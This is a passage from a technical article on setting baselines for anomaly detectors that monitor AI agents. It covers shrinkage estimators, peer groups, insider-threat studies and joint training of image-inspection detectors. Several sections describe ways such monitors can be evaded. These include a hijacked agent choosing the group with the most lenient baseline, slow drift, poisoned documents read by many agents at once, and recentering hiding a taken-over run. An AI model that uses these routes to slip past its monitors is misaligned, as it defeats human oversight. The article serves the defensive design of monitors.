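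In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) by default treats all values of τ as equally plausible before seeing the data. This works for eight schools whose test-coaching programmes differ in effect, but with only three of the schools it still gives weight to absurdly large values of τ. With one or two groups, it leads to no shrinkage. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman recommends adding mild outside knowledge through a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, with its scale set somewhat above the value one expects for τ. A builder could take that scale from similar agents or from an earlier version of the same ones.

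A common alternative, the inverse-gamma prior, can force τ towards zero without the user noticing. In the simulations reported in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates in most settings but wider intervals.

When a detector has only a few runs per task, overestimating τ is usually safer than underestimating it, because it moves the estimates towards each task's own average instead of towards full pooling.

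The threshold should also reflect the uncertainty about τ. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives an approximate correction, which increases the variance of the estimate by twice the squared distance that shrinkage moved it, divided by two less than the number of other tasks. The correction is small for a task near the overall average and large for an outlying one. The estimate for the unusual task above moved by about 1.78, so with ten other tasks the correction would raise the threshold from 2.45 to about 3.2 above the estimate. That alone would cut the task's false alarms from 26% to about 8%.

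The number of runs usually differs between tasks. The formula for w still applies, with each task's own n, but the builder has to estimate τ numerically. Efron and Morris did this for rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate only to 19%. Raw averages are similarly unreliable for ranking agents, because the agents at the top and bottom will often be the ones with the fewest runs.

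Shrinkage doesn't have to make the estimate for any task worse, even when tasks have unequal numbers of runs. Morris (2012) showed that if the two-level model is right, a shrinkage method can have an expected error no larger than that of separate averages for every component. This expectation averages over the true values the model could produce, so the result doesn't guarantee a better estimate for a task already known to be unusual.

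### Counts of tool calls

Tool calls are counts, and a bell curve describes small counts poorly. The usual replacement is the Poisson–gamma model. In this model, each task has an average rate of calls, and the number of calls in a single run follows a Poisson distribution whose mean and variance both equal that rate. The rates vary between tasks according to a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.

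A gamma distribution with parameters a and b has average a/b and variance a/b². After n runs with y calls in total, the estimated rate is

(a + y)/(b + n).

The prior knowledge therefore acts like b earlier runs with a total of a calls. Since σ² equals the average rate here, b again equals σ²/τ².

Suppose the triage agent serves many customers, with an overall average of 3 calls per run and a standard deviation of 1 between customers' averages. Then b = 3 and a = 9. The number of calls in a customer's next run follows a negative binomial distribution, which is wider than the Poisson because it includes uncertainty about the customer's rate. The last column of the table gives the lowest count that at most 1% of normal runs would reach.

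| Customer's recorded runs | Own average | Shrunken average | Flag a run from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 | 10 calls |
| 2 runs, 0 calls in total | 0 | 1.8 | 7 calls |
| 2 runs, 10 calls in total | 5 | 3.8 | 11 calls |
| 10 runs, 50 calls in total | 5 | 4.5 | 11 calls |

The second row shows the strongest reason to shrink counts. If baselines were fully separate, a customer whose two recorded runs needed no tool calls would have an estimated rate of zero, and the detector would flag the agent's first call for that customer. The same would happen with any rare event, such as a deleted file or an outgoing email. In the last two rows, the threshold stays at 11 because the rise in the estimate is offset by the fall in its uncertainty.

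Real counts may not be Poisson. For the easy tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, a Poisson model would predict a spread of 1.4 calls, but the observed spread was 0.7. For the hard tasks, it would predict 1.7, but the observed spread was 2.4. A Poisson threshold would be too lenient for the easy tasks and probably too strict for the hard ones. Builders should compare the variance of repeated runs with their average before using a Poisson model.

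### Spreads

Shrinkage also offers a compromise between one shared spread and a separate spread for each task. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, developed the standard method for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once but usually in only a few samples. In the terms used here, the moderated variance of a task is

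(d₀s₀² + ds²)/(d₀ + d),

where s² is the task's own variance and d its degrees of freedom, n − 1. The typical variance across tasks is s₀², and d₀ is the number of degrees of freedom that this typical value is worth. The method estimates both from the scatter of the observed variances. If they scatter no more than chance would produce, d₀ is infinite and all tasks share one spread. The threshold then comes from a t distribution with d₀ + d degrees of freedom instead of d.

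Smyth tested how well the method detected genes that had truly changed, a test closer to anomaly detection than squared error is. Each simulated data set had 15,000 genes, of which 300 had changed. Each gene had four degrees of freedom, the number five runs would give. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a random changed gene scores above a random unchanged one.

| How much the true spreads differ | One shared spread | Own spread | Moderated spread |
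|---|---|---|---|
| A lot (d₀ = 1) | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| Moderately (d₀ = 4) | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Hardly (d₀ = 1,000) | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.771 |

The moderated spread was best or tied for best each time, but the differences in AUROC are small, and the data came from the model that the method assumes. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a detector uses a strict one, at which the gain can be much larger. Suppose every task has five runs and its own average, and spreads vary as in the middle row, with s₀ = 1, so that 95% of tasks have a σ between 0.6 and 2.9. At an overall false alarm rate of 1%, one shared threshold catches about 46% of faults of size 4, using each task's own spread catches about 48%, and using the moderated spread catches about 68%.

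In practice, d₀ is often small. Smyth estimated it at 4.2 in an experiment on zebrafish and 3.7 in one on mice, so the typical variance carried about as much weight as five runs. In the zebrafish data, the moderated method ranked both copies of the gene known to be defective at the top, while the shared and separate spreads did not. It is not known whether the spreads of agents' tasks vary as much as those of genes, but a builder can find out by estimating d₀ from logs.

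### Many features at once

A detector that uses several features must also account for how they vary together. If runs with more tool calls normally take longer, a long run is suspicious when it has few calls but not when it has many. The usual score, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for this using the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.

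The covariance matrix grows quickly as features are added, and the 16 features that Pathak and colleagues used would require 136 numbers per task. Five runs are too few to estimate them. The estimated matrix would show no variation in at least 12 of the 16 independent directions, which would make the distance impossible to calculate. The simplest solution is to give each task its own average but share one covariance matrix, which the builder can estimate from all tasks together, as with a shared spread. This assumes that features vary together in the same way in every task.

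Jerome Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis, published in 1989, relaxes that assumption with two adjustable weights. The first mixes the task's own covariance matrix with the shared one, and the second mixes the result with a matrix in which all features have the same variance and none are correlated. Friedman chose the weights by testing how well the method sorted held-out cases into known classes. A monitoring team without labelled faults could instead choose the weights that make held-out normal runs most probable.

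Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's 2004 estimator shrinks a single covariance matrix towards the same plain matrix. It calculates the weight directly from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix entries. It doesn't use data from other tasks, so it suits a builder who has one task with many features or wants to stabilise the shared matrix.

Again, low squared error doesn't ensure good alarms. Suppose two features, such as tool calls and returned results, each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference is then nearly constant, so a run in which they diverge stands out. Shrinking the covariance matrix by 20% towards the plain one hardly changes its entries, but it cuts that run's score by more than half. A detector with too smooth a covariance matrix first misses faults that break a tight relation between features.

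### When tasks may learn from one another

All these methods assume that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before looking at the runs, the builder has no reason to expect one task's average to be higher than another's. Fifty customers with similar tickets may meet this condition, but the triage agent and the reporting agent do not, since anyone who knows what they do can predict which will make more calls. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that learning from others always raises the question "Which others?"

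Exchangeability can fail in an easily overlooked way, because rare tasks borrow the most and the data they borrow come mostly from frequent tasks. Suppose the frequent tasks have σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and rare tasks tend to be more complicated and average 3 higher. After one recorded run, a rare task's own average has a weight of only 0.2, and the detector flags about 44% of its normal runs. A builder can check for this by plotting task averages against the number of runs.

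If something measurable explains the differences, the builder can shrink towards a prediction instead of the overall average. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this with the kidney function of 157 volunteers. Kidney function declines with age, so the sensible target for a 55-year-old is the value the trend predicts at that age. For a reporting agent, the target could depend on the requested length of the report. τ is then the spread around the prediction, which is usually smaller, so tasks can borrow more. However, the predictor has to be something a fault cannot change. If the expected number of tool calls depends on how many documents the agent opened, an agent that wrongly opens hundreds of documents raises its own threshold.

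Another option is to divide the tasks into groups and shrink within each group, which leaves fewer tasks to learn from in each. Efron and Morris tried this on 17 simulated error rates of a statistical test, which they expected to be closer to the nominal 5% in larger samples. Estimating each rate separately gave a total squared error of 18.9, and shrinking all 17 by one rule reduced it to 10.2. Using one rule for the smaller samples and another for the larger ones reduced it only slightly further, to 9.9, although the two groups differed as expected.

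## Deciding which runs share a baseline

Shrinkage works best among similar tasks, so a builder has to decide which runs belong together. The simplest way is to group runs by a declared label, such as the agent's role. If labels are missing or misleading, an algorithm can cluster agents by their past behaviour. Groups can also be nested (runs within an agent, agents within a customer, customers within a domain), with each level's baseline shrunk toward the one above it. Or the builder can skip grouping and train one model that takes both the run and its context as input.

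### Ten runs per cell

Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded runs, spread evenly over 20 tasks and 50 customers. That makes 500 runs per task and 200 per customer, but only ten for each of the 1,000 combinations of task and customer. Real traffic is uneven, so many combinations would have one or two runs, or none.

Whether ten runs are enough depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose σ is 1 within a cell, task averages have a spread of 2, and customer averages have a spread of 0.5. Some customers also use a particular task in their own way, which adds a further spread of 0.3 between cells. As before, the fault adds 4, the overall false alarm rate is 1%, and the builder knows the spreads.

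| Baseline | Faults caught, 10,000 runs | Faults caught, 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 28% | 28% |
| One per customer | 29% | 29% |
| One per task | 87% | 87% |
| One per task and customer | 93% | 83% |
| Task average, adjusted for the customer | 93% | 93% |

Separate baselines for each customer barely help here, although they may be the obvious choice for a company that already stores its data by customer. In the last row, the prediction for each cell is the task's average plus the amount by which the customer usually differs from other customers. This requires 69 independent estimates instead of 1,000, so it works almost as well with only two runs per cell. The builder can also shrink each cell's own average towards this prediction. With ten runs per cell, the cell's own average gets a weight of 0.47 and detection rises to 94%.

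Nested levels work similarly. An agent's average shrinks towards its customer's average, which shrinks towards the domain's. An agent with only two runs therefore relies mainly on the customer's other agents, and on the domain only if the customer is also new.

Learned detectors need far more data than averages do. *AnomLocal*, a 2026 study of network security, suggests that a local model overfits if its site has fewer than about 10,000 records, and that a global model misses local patterns once sites differ by more than about 40–50% in feature variance. By the 10,000-record limit, the company above has enough runs for one learned detector.

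### Labels and clusters

An agent can be labelled before its first run, but the label may be a poor guide to what the agent does. Security teams usually group employees by their personnel records. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum et al., 2022) argues that people with the same job title often do different work, and that some keep doing their old tasks after they officially change division. Two "support agents" with different tools may likewise do different work. A general-purpose agent does many tasks under one name, so each of its runs needs a task label. Someone other than the agent should assign that label, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise choose the group with the most lenient baseline.

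Clustering groups tasks by their actual behaviour, but it can also group them by random variation. If an algorithm splits identical tasks with five runs each into a high half and a low half by their averages, the halves will differ by about 0.7σ by chance alone. That difference disappears in new runs, so thresholds set to flag 1% of normal runs in each half will instead flag 2.4% in the low half and 0.4% in the high half. A builder can check for this by clustering on one month's runs and comparing the groups on the next month's.

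### What one wrong member does

Suppose nine agents behave identically, with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth, whose normal runs average 5 higher, is grouped with them by mistake. The group's average rises by 0.5 and its standard deviation grows to 1.8. The usual threshold, 2.33 standard deviations above the average, is now 4.7 above the nine agents' true average. The detector therefore catches 24% of faults of size 4 in their runs, down from 95%, and it falsely flags 62% of the tenth agent's normal runs.

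If the tenth agent's runs average 5 lower instead, the detector catches 62% of the faults in the nine agents and almost none in the tenth.

Setting the threshold from ranked scores doesn't help. If the builder chooses the score that 1% of the group's normal runs exceed, nearly all of those runs come from the tenth agent, which normally scores higher than the others. The threshold is then so high that the detector catches about 1% of the faults in the other nine.

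### Grouping employees by their log-ins

In work for the security company Securonix, Hawryluk and colleagues tested several groupings on real records of 7,504 employees at one enterprise over 27 days. For each hour, they counted how many different machines or services an employee logged in to, because an intruder exploring a network tends to try many. They fitted six Bayesian models to the first 20 days. In the last seven, they raised an alert whenever a count was above the model's 99% prediction interval.

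The simplest model uses one log-in rate for everybody, and the others add the hour of the week, the employee's group and the log-in method (Kerberos or NTLM, two Windows protocols). The groups came from either personnel records or one of four clustering methods. The table compares the personnel groups with the best-performing clusters, which came from a Gaussian mixture model. It shows each model's alert rate and how much better the model fits than the single rate, in thousands of units of log-likelihood, corrected for the model's flexibility.

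| What the model includes | Alert rate, 12 personnel groups | Alert rate, 8 clusters | Gain in fit, personnel groups | Gain in fit, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everybody | 1.10% | 1.10% | – | – |
| Hour of the week only | 0.70% | 0.70% | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Group only | 0.70% | 0.69% | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Group and hour | 0.63% | 0.63% | 13.6 | 18.7 |
| Group, hour and log-in method | 0.60% | 0.57% | 25.2 | 33.3 |

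Out of 439,689 hourly counts, the fall from 1.10% to 0.57% removes about 2,300 alerts in a week. Not all of this is due to the groups, because using the hour of the week without any groups lowers the rate to 0.70%, which is three quarters of the total reduction. Adding the clusters lowers it by another 0.07 percentage points, and adding the log-in method by 0.06. But the clusters alone lower the rate to 0.69%, so their effect largely overlaps with that of the hour of the week, and the share attributed to each depends on which is added first.

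A bigger problem is that nobody knew which log-ins, if any, were attacks. Fewer alerts can mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and a model with extremely wide intervals would have raised the fewest alerts. Hawryluk and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labels but still prefer the models with the fewest alerts.

The gain in fit is a better guide, because needlessly wide intervals reduce a model's fit. By this measure the log-in method contributes most, then the hour, then the clusters, and the personnel groups contribute little. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the clusters contribute, because the algorithm formed them from the same 20 days used to fit the models.

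The study doesn't test a baseline for each employee, and it provides little evidence about shrinkage. The sixth model shares information about the log-in method across groups, but it assumes the groups differ so much that each group's estimate hardly depends on the others' data. Its alert rates are within 0.01 points of the fifth model's.

### Labelled attacks

Most labelled evidence comes from the CERT dataset, for which Carnegie Mellon University simulated an organisation's computer logs and inserted employees who steal data or sabotage systems. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that use the dataset, mostly its less realistic version 4.2. That version covers 17 months of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of whom turn malicious, and 966 of its 330,452 daily records contain malicious activity.

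*A Fusion Model Based on Dynamic Web Browsing Behavior Analysis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares individual and peer baselines on the web-browsing logs. The individual score measures whether an employee visits new sites faster than their own history predicts. The peer score groups employees by the sites they visit and measures whether an employee has moved further than usual from the rest of their group. A third score is a weighted average of the two. The table shows the results for a weight of 0.7 on the individual score, averaged over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

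| Score | AUROC | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.838 | 10.7% | 25.5% |
| Peer | 0.753 | 24.5% | 36.0% |
| Combined | 0.884 | 11.4% | 22.5% |

The individual baseline's advantage depends on how much data it learns from. When the share of data used for learning fell from 80% to 20%, its AUROC dropped from 0.866 to 0.787, while the peer baseline's stayed at about 0.75. This matches the theory that a lack of data hurts separate baselines much more than shared ones. The combined score's AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.849 but remained the highest.

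The two scores measure different things, though, so part of the gap may not come from whose history serves as the baseline. Woodall, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring*, make the same criticism of a comparison in which one method used information about subgroups and the other used only statistics of the whole network. They suggest it would have been fairer to compute the second method's statistics for each subgroup too. Wang, Liu and colleagues also chose each threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates on the labelled test data, so a real deployment would do worse.

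Other studies test one kind of baseline at a time. Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022), in *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, trained a separate model for each employee and caught 88% of malicious days, with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. Because malicious days are rare, that rate works out to almost 23,000 false alarms for about 850 correct ones.

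*Enhancing Insider Threat Detection Using User-Based Sequencing and Transformer Encoders* (2025) reports better figures for a neural network that processes each employee's activity as a sequence. The network detected 99.43% of malicious cases, with a false alarm rate of 5.71%. The reported accuracy of 96.61% implies that about 45% of the test cases were malicious. If malicious days were as rare as in version 4.2, the same error rates would make about 19 out of 20 alarms false. The studies also differ in features, test cases and thresholds, so the better figures are not evidence for sharing a baseline.

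*Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles* (Le and Zincir-Heywood, 2021) combined the two approaches. It trained a single model for all employees, but in some versions the model received only the difference between an employee's current activity and that employee's previous 7, 30 or 60 days. In those versions, each employee has an individual average and everything else is shared. The system found 60% of the malicious employees when analysts examined the most suspicious 0.1% of the data, and all of them when analysts examined less than 5%. This design is attractive for agents because it needs only enough runs to estimate each agent's average.

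A shared model's anomaly score can also depend on who somebody is instead of what they did. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) fine-tuned one language model on the daily records of harmless employees and scored each new record by how badly the model predicted its text. Each record contains a profile (the employee's place in the organisation and simulated personality) and a list of activities.

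| Part of the record that counts towards the score | AUROC against normal days of all employees | AUROC against the same employee's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Activities | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| Both | 0.663 | 0.684 |

When the profile counted toward the score, an employee with an unusual profile could get a high score on an ordinary day. For 58 of the 70 insiders, leaving it out of the score improved the ranking of their own days. The model could still use the profile to predict activities.

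Angdembay also points out a weakness in the usual test. In these data, 99.53% of the pairs used to compute the ordinary AUROC compare one employee's malicious day with another employee's normal day. A detector for agents could likewise score well on a mixed test set because faulty runs happen to come from unusual agents, and still be poor at telling an agent's bad runs from its good ones.

None of these studies compares global, per-role and per-user baselines using the same features and false alarm rate. The simulated data may also favour separate baselines, because real people are less predictable than simulated ones. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade* that the CERT data understate false alarms for this reason.

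### Context instead of groups

Google has used the Facade detector against insider threats since 2018. It learns from all employees together but scores each action against the context of the person who took it. That context includes the person's job type, length of service, and the colleagues with whom they share meetings, code reviews, a manager or a cost centre. One neural network converts the context into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the document, table or internal site, based on who has used it before. The anomaly score is the distance between the two lists.

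For training, Kantchelian and colleagues used ordinary activity as examples of normal behaviour and made artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's action with another's context. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model trained like this ranks events by

P(action | context) / P(action).

The lower this ratio, called the lift, the more suspicious the event. Suppose agents read the payroll table in 1% of all runs, but in 20% of the payroll agent's runs and 0.01% of the triage agent's. The lift is 20 for the payroll agent and 0.01 for the triage agent. The payroll agent's reads are therefore not suspicious, even if it accounts for a tiny share of all runs. A fully pooled baseline would treat a read of this table as equally rare for both agents.

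To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work. In a company of over 100,000 employees, Facade found three or four of the fifteen with ten audits a day, a workload analysts can manage. At Bertrand and colleagues' false alarm rate of 6.9%, a company of that size would have about 6,900 false alarms a day. Kantchelian and colleagues did not run per-user or per-role baselines on the same attacks, so their test shows that the approach is workable, but not that it works better than those baselines.

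Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, such as copying files that the person needs anyway. It also can't handle AI agents in its present form, because agents have no meetings or managers from which to infer their peers. Kantchelian and colleagues call the choice of suitable features for agents an open question. An agent's tools, permissions and owner might work, but that is untested.

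One of Facade's filters could be risky to use on agents. It drops a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, on the assumption that an attacker can't easily compromise many people at once. For requests to internal systems, it cut the false alarms needed to find the first attacks by a factor of more than 20. But many agents may run on the same model and read the same poisoned document, so they can all go wrong at once, and the filter would then discard the evidence.

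### Peer groups in a draft standard for agents

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for monitoring agents that includes peer groups. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. The task force lists the first version, from April 2026, as an individual draft with no formal status. The second version, dated 26 August 2026, is still labelled a work in progress and contains no experiments.

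In the draft, agents in a peer group share a purpose, deployment, framework or role. An analyser keeps a baseline for each agent and one for its group, each over both a short and a long period. It scores every event from 0 to 1 using a weighted average of measures for the rate of events, the mix of events, the choice of tools and agreement with the peer baseline.

An agent's own baseline and its peer baseline protect against different attacks. In the draft's main example, planted instructions make a shopping agent that normally pays about $40 send repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient. The agent's own history is enough to catch this. The peer baseline is meant to catch an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour so slowly that its own baseline shifts too.

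Sharif leaves the weights to the implementer, who could give an agent's own baseline the same weight after five events as after 5,000. In shrinkage, the weights depend on how much history the agent has. Averaging scores can also hide a clear signal. With equal weights, an event that deviates as far as possible from the agent's own baseline (a score of 1) but looks normal for the group (a score of 0) gets only 0.5. The implementer could instead raise an alarm when either score exceeds its own threshold, but if each threshold flags 1% of normal events, the two together can flag up to 2%.

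The draft requires a recognised authority to sign a list of the group's members, to prevent an agent from claiming membership of a group with a more permissive baseline. The list states the group's purpose and how long the list is valid, and the authority can revoke it. The signature proves who put an agent in the group, but not that the agent behaves like the others. The tenth agent in the example above could be on a validly signed list and still spoil the baseline for the other nine. The authority would need to check the members' behaviour before signing, for instance by comparing their averages and individual false alarm rates on recent normal runs.

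## One learned detector for many kinds of normal: evidence from industrial inspection

Grouping agents correctly would matter less if a single learned detector could recognise many kinds of normal behaviour. The best evidence on whether this works comes from visual inspection in factories, where researchers have trained the same detectors separately for each product and jointly on all products, then tested them on images with known defects. Such controlled comparisons are rare for AI agents.

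The most common test is MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product. Ten are objects, such as bottles, cables and screws, and five are textures, such as carpet and leather. The training set contains 3,629 images, all of good items. The test set contains 467 images of good items and 1,258 of defective ones. In the comparison with AI agents, a product corresponds to a task and an image to a run. The results below are AUROCs in percent, calculated for each product and then averaged unless stated otherwise.

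### What joint training cost in 2022

In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), You, Cui and colleagues trained six existing detectors on all 15 products at once. They compared the results with those for separate training, which they took mostly from the detectors' original papers. They also built UniAD, a detector designed for joint training, and trained it both ways themselves.

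| Detector | One per product | One for all products |
|---|---|---|
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| CutPaste | 96.1 | 77.5 |
| PaDiM | 95.5 | 84.2 |
| UniAD | 96.6 | 96.5 |

DRAEM's drop in AUROC from 98.0 to 88.1 is worse than it may look. If the scores of good and faulty items followed bell curves of equal width, the drop would mean catching 26% of faults instead of 72% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

PaDiM's drop in performance is the easiest to explain. The method fits a bell curve to the features of normal images at each position in the picture. When the pool contains 15 products, each curve must be wide enough to cover bottles as well as screws, which is the familiar problem with full pooling.

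The effect of joint training also varies by category, which the averages don't show. DRAEM's mean AUROC for the five textures is 99.1 with separate or joint training, so its entire loss comes from the ten objects, where the mean falls from 97 to 83. For cables it falls from 91.8 to 57.8, little better than guessing. UniAD's overall average is nearly the same with either kind of training, but joint training raised its result for pills from 88.3 to 93.7 and lowered it for screws from 91.9 to 87.5.

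### How a detector learns to copy faults

UniAD, like many detectors, works by reconstruction. A network trained on ordinary photographs converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, its features. A second network is trained, only on good items, to reproduce these features. The anomaly score is the difference between the second network's input and its output. This network should fail to reproduce a scratch's features because its training data contained no scratches.

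However, the network can do well in training by simply copying its input, and then it will copy the scratch too. This becomes more likely as the normal examples become more varied. Suppose a simple network has to reproduce the number of tool calls in a run, using the formula output = w × input + b. If every normal run has exactly 3 calls, the network can learn to output 3 regardless of the input, and a faulty run with 12 calls leaves an error of 9. If half of the normal runs have 3 calls and half have 40, the only values that reproduce both are w = 1 and b = 0. The network then outputs 12 for the faulty run, and the error is zero.

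You et al. observed this in larger networks. During joint training, the error in reproducing good items kept falling, but detection of faults peaked and then dropped sharply. When they trained one of the networks separately for each product, detection kept improving. A very small error on normal runs therefore doesn't prove to a monitoring team that its detector works. Without known faults to test on, the team also can't tell when to stop training.

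UniAD makes copying harder in three ways. Its output depends on learned patterns, called queries, which reflect the good items seen in training. Masking makes it rebuild each patch without using that patch or its neighbours. It also has to remove noise added to its input features. Without any of these measures, the joint detector's AUROC was 69.5. One query raised it to 87.6, and adding either the masking or the noise raised it to at least 95.0. All the measures together gave 96.5.

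### The same detail in different contexts

A joint detector can also confuse one kind of normal with another. Having learned to reproduce every product, it may also reproduce a part of one product that appears as a fault in another. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this inter-class interference and considers it the main problem left once copying is under control. The paper's remedy is to train with product labels, which factories can easily record because different products usually run on different lines.

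*BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes the two problems as a dilemma, because a network that retains too much information about its input copies faults, while one that retains too little mixes up the products. Its method needs no product labels and scores 99.1 on MVTec-AD with one detector for all products.

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents Dinomaly2, a reconstruction detector that handles context with a subtraction called context-aware recentering. The network that extracts the features also produces a summary vector for the whole image. Dinomaly2 subtracts this vector from the features of every patch, so the second network has to reproduce only the differences.

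Guo, Lu and colleagues explain the idea with traffic. Cars are normal on a highway and abnormal on a pavement, and the reverse is true for pedestrians. A joint detector trained on both scenes may learn to accept cars and pedestrians anywhere. Suppose a patch showing a car has a value of 10 on some feature, and the summary has a value of 8 for a highway and 2 for a pavement. Subtracting the summary leaves 2 for the car on the highway and 8 for the car on the pavement. The detector has learned to reproduce only the first value.

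The table shows what recentering contributes on MVTec-AD and on VisA, a set of 12 more complex products. Dinomaly2 has four other components, which mainly discourage copying. One of them randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All versions had a shortened training run.

| Version of Dinomaly2 | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five components | 98.73 | 96.23 |
| Recentering only | 98.97 | 97.42 |
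| The other four components | 99.64 | 98.21 |
| All five | 99.74 | 98.89 |

The gains look small because the results are already near 100. On VisA, adding recentering to the other four components closes 38% of the remaining gap to 100.

Recentering resembles the insider-threat system of Le and Zincir-Heywood, which gives a shared model only the difference between an employee's current and past activity. Dinomaly2 instead uses a summary of the image under inspection as its reference point, so it needs neither a label nor a history, but a fault in the image can shift that reference point. A scratch hardly changes the summary of a bottle, but if an attacker's instructions take over an agent's entire run, a summary of that run will change along with its details, and subtracting it may hide the attack. For agents, a summary of the assigned task would be a safer reference than a summary of what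 the agent did.

### When joint training costs nothing

With all its components and full training, Dinomaly2 scores 99.8 on MVTec-AD and 99.2 on VisA, whether it uses one detector per product or one for all products. Shrinkage theory would predict roughly this result for a well-designed joint detector, because MVTec-AD has about 240 training images per product, so a separate detector has little to gain from other products' data. But with scores this close to 100, any difference would be hard to see.

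Dinomaly2 also works with very little data. Trained jointly on four good images per product, 60 in total, it scores 98.1 on MVTec-AD. With 16 per product, it scores 99.0. These results don't show whether each product benefits from the images of the other 14, because Guo, Lu and colleagues did not train separate detectors on the same four images.

Much of this success probably comes from the network that extracts the features. Guo, Lu and colleagues tried many such networks and found that detection depended closely on how well a network's features classify ordinary photographs (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Even the "separate" detectors therefore rely on the same general knowledge of images, and each learns only what is normal for its own product.

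On harder images, many detectors still score lower when one model is trained on all products. Kruse, Schween and Rosenhahn (2026), in *MATCH*, tested a new detector on Real-IAD, which has 30 products photographed from five angles. It scored 91.2 with one model per product and 87.5 with one model for all, though they had not designed it for joint training. For two older detectors, Kruse and colleagues report scores for separate models, and Guo, Lu and colleagues report scores for a joint model. Reverse Distillation scored 89.3 with separate models and 83.0 with a joint one, while SimpleNet scored 86.4 and 57.2. Because these pairs come from different studies, small differences between them would mean little, but SimpleNet's drop of 29.2 points is too large to dismiss.

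The best joint detector can nevertheless beat separate detectors of other designs. The largest version of Dinomaly2 scores 92.1 on Real-IAD with one model for all 30 products, slightly more than the separately trained MATCH models. But it uses larger images and a stronger feature network, so the comparison is better evidence about design than about sharing one model.

Joint training was better in at least one case outside image inspection. *UD-ASD* (2026) detects faults from machine sounds, and its joint version includes a component that helps it tell the machines apart. That version did better than the same design trained separately for each machine, both overall and on five of the machines.

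### From 30 products to 160

Fifteen or 30 products may be about as many as one company has agent tasks, but a platform could have hundreds of tasks. In *Real-IAD Variety*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled images of 160 products from 28 industries and trained joint detectors on increasingly large subsets. The table includes UniAD, the original Dinomaly (which lacks recentering) and AdaptCLIP. AdaptCLIP learns about defects from other datasets and is given no images of these products before the test.

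| Number of products | UniAD | Dinomaly | AdaptCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78.5 | 91.4 | 73.2 |
| 60 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 72.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 87.9 | 72.6 |
| 160 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 72.9 |

Harder products in the larger subsets are unlikely to explain the lower averages alone, because AdaptCLIP's results stayed steady when it was tested on the same products without being trained on them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the joint detectors settle on generic features that lose the details of individual products, and that they copy faults. They did not test these explanations. They also did not train separate detectors for the 160 products, so the size of the loss compared with full separation is unknown. The trend is not perfectly regular either, as one detector, MambaAD, fell from 87.4 with 30 products to 72.5 with 100, then recovered to 81.7 with 160.

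AdaptCLIP's score across all 160 products rises from 72.9 to 88.1 when it has four good images of each product as a reference. Dinomaly, which trained on all the available good images, scores lower, at 85.4. AdaptCLIP uses a kind of partial pooling, because it combines general knowledge about defects with a few examples of each product. A platform with hundreds of agent tasks might do better with this arrangement than with one detector trained on everybody's runs, although these image tests don't guarantee it.

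### Sharing the model and sharing the threshold

An AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but calculating it for each product and averaging the results has the same effect as giving each product its own threshold. The usual test does this, so even a jointly trained detector gets some help from product labels. To remove that help, Guo, Lu and colleagues mixed the images of all products and calculated a single AUROC. In about 14 out of 15 of the pairs it compares, the faulty item and the good item are different products.

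Guo, Han and colleagues (2024) had run the same test earlier in *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment*, and they also reported results for joint models with a threshold for each product. Together with the results for separate models, these show the effect of each of the two decisions on MVTec-AD.

| Detector | Separate models, separate thresholds | Joint model, separate thresholds | Joint model, one threshold |
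|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 96.3 | 89.0 |
| Reverse Distillation | 98.5 | 97.8 | 85.0 |
| UniAD | 96.6 | 96.5 | 91.1 |
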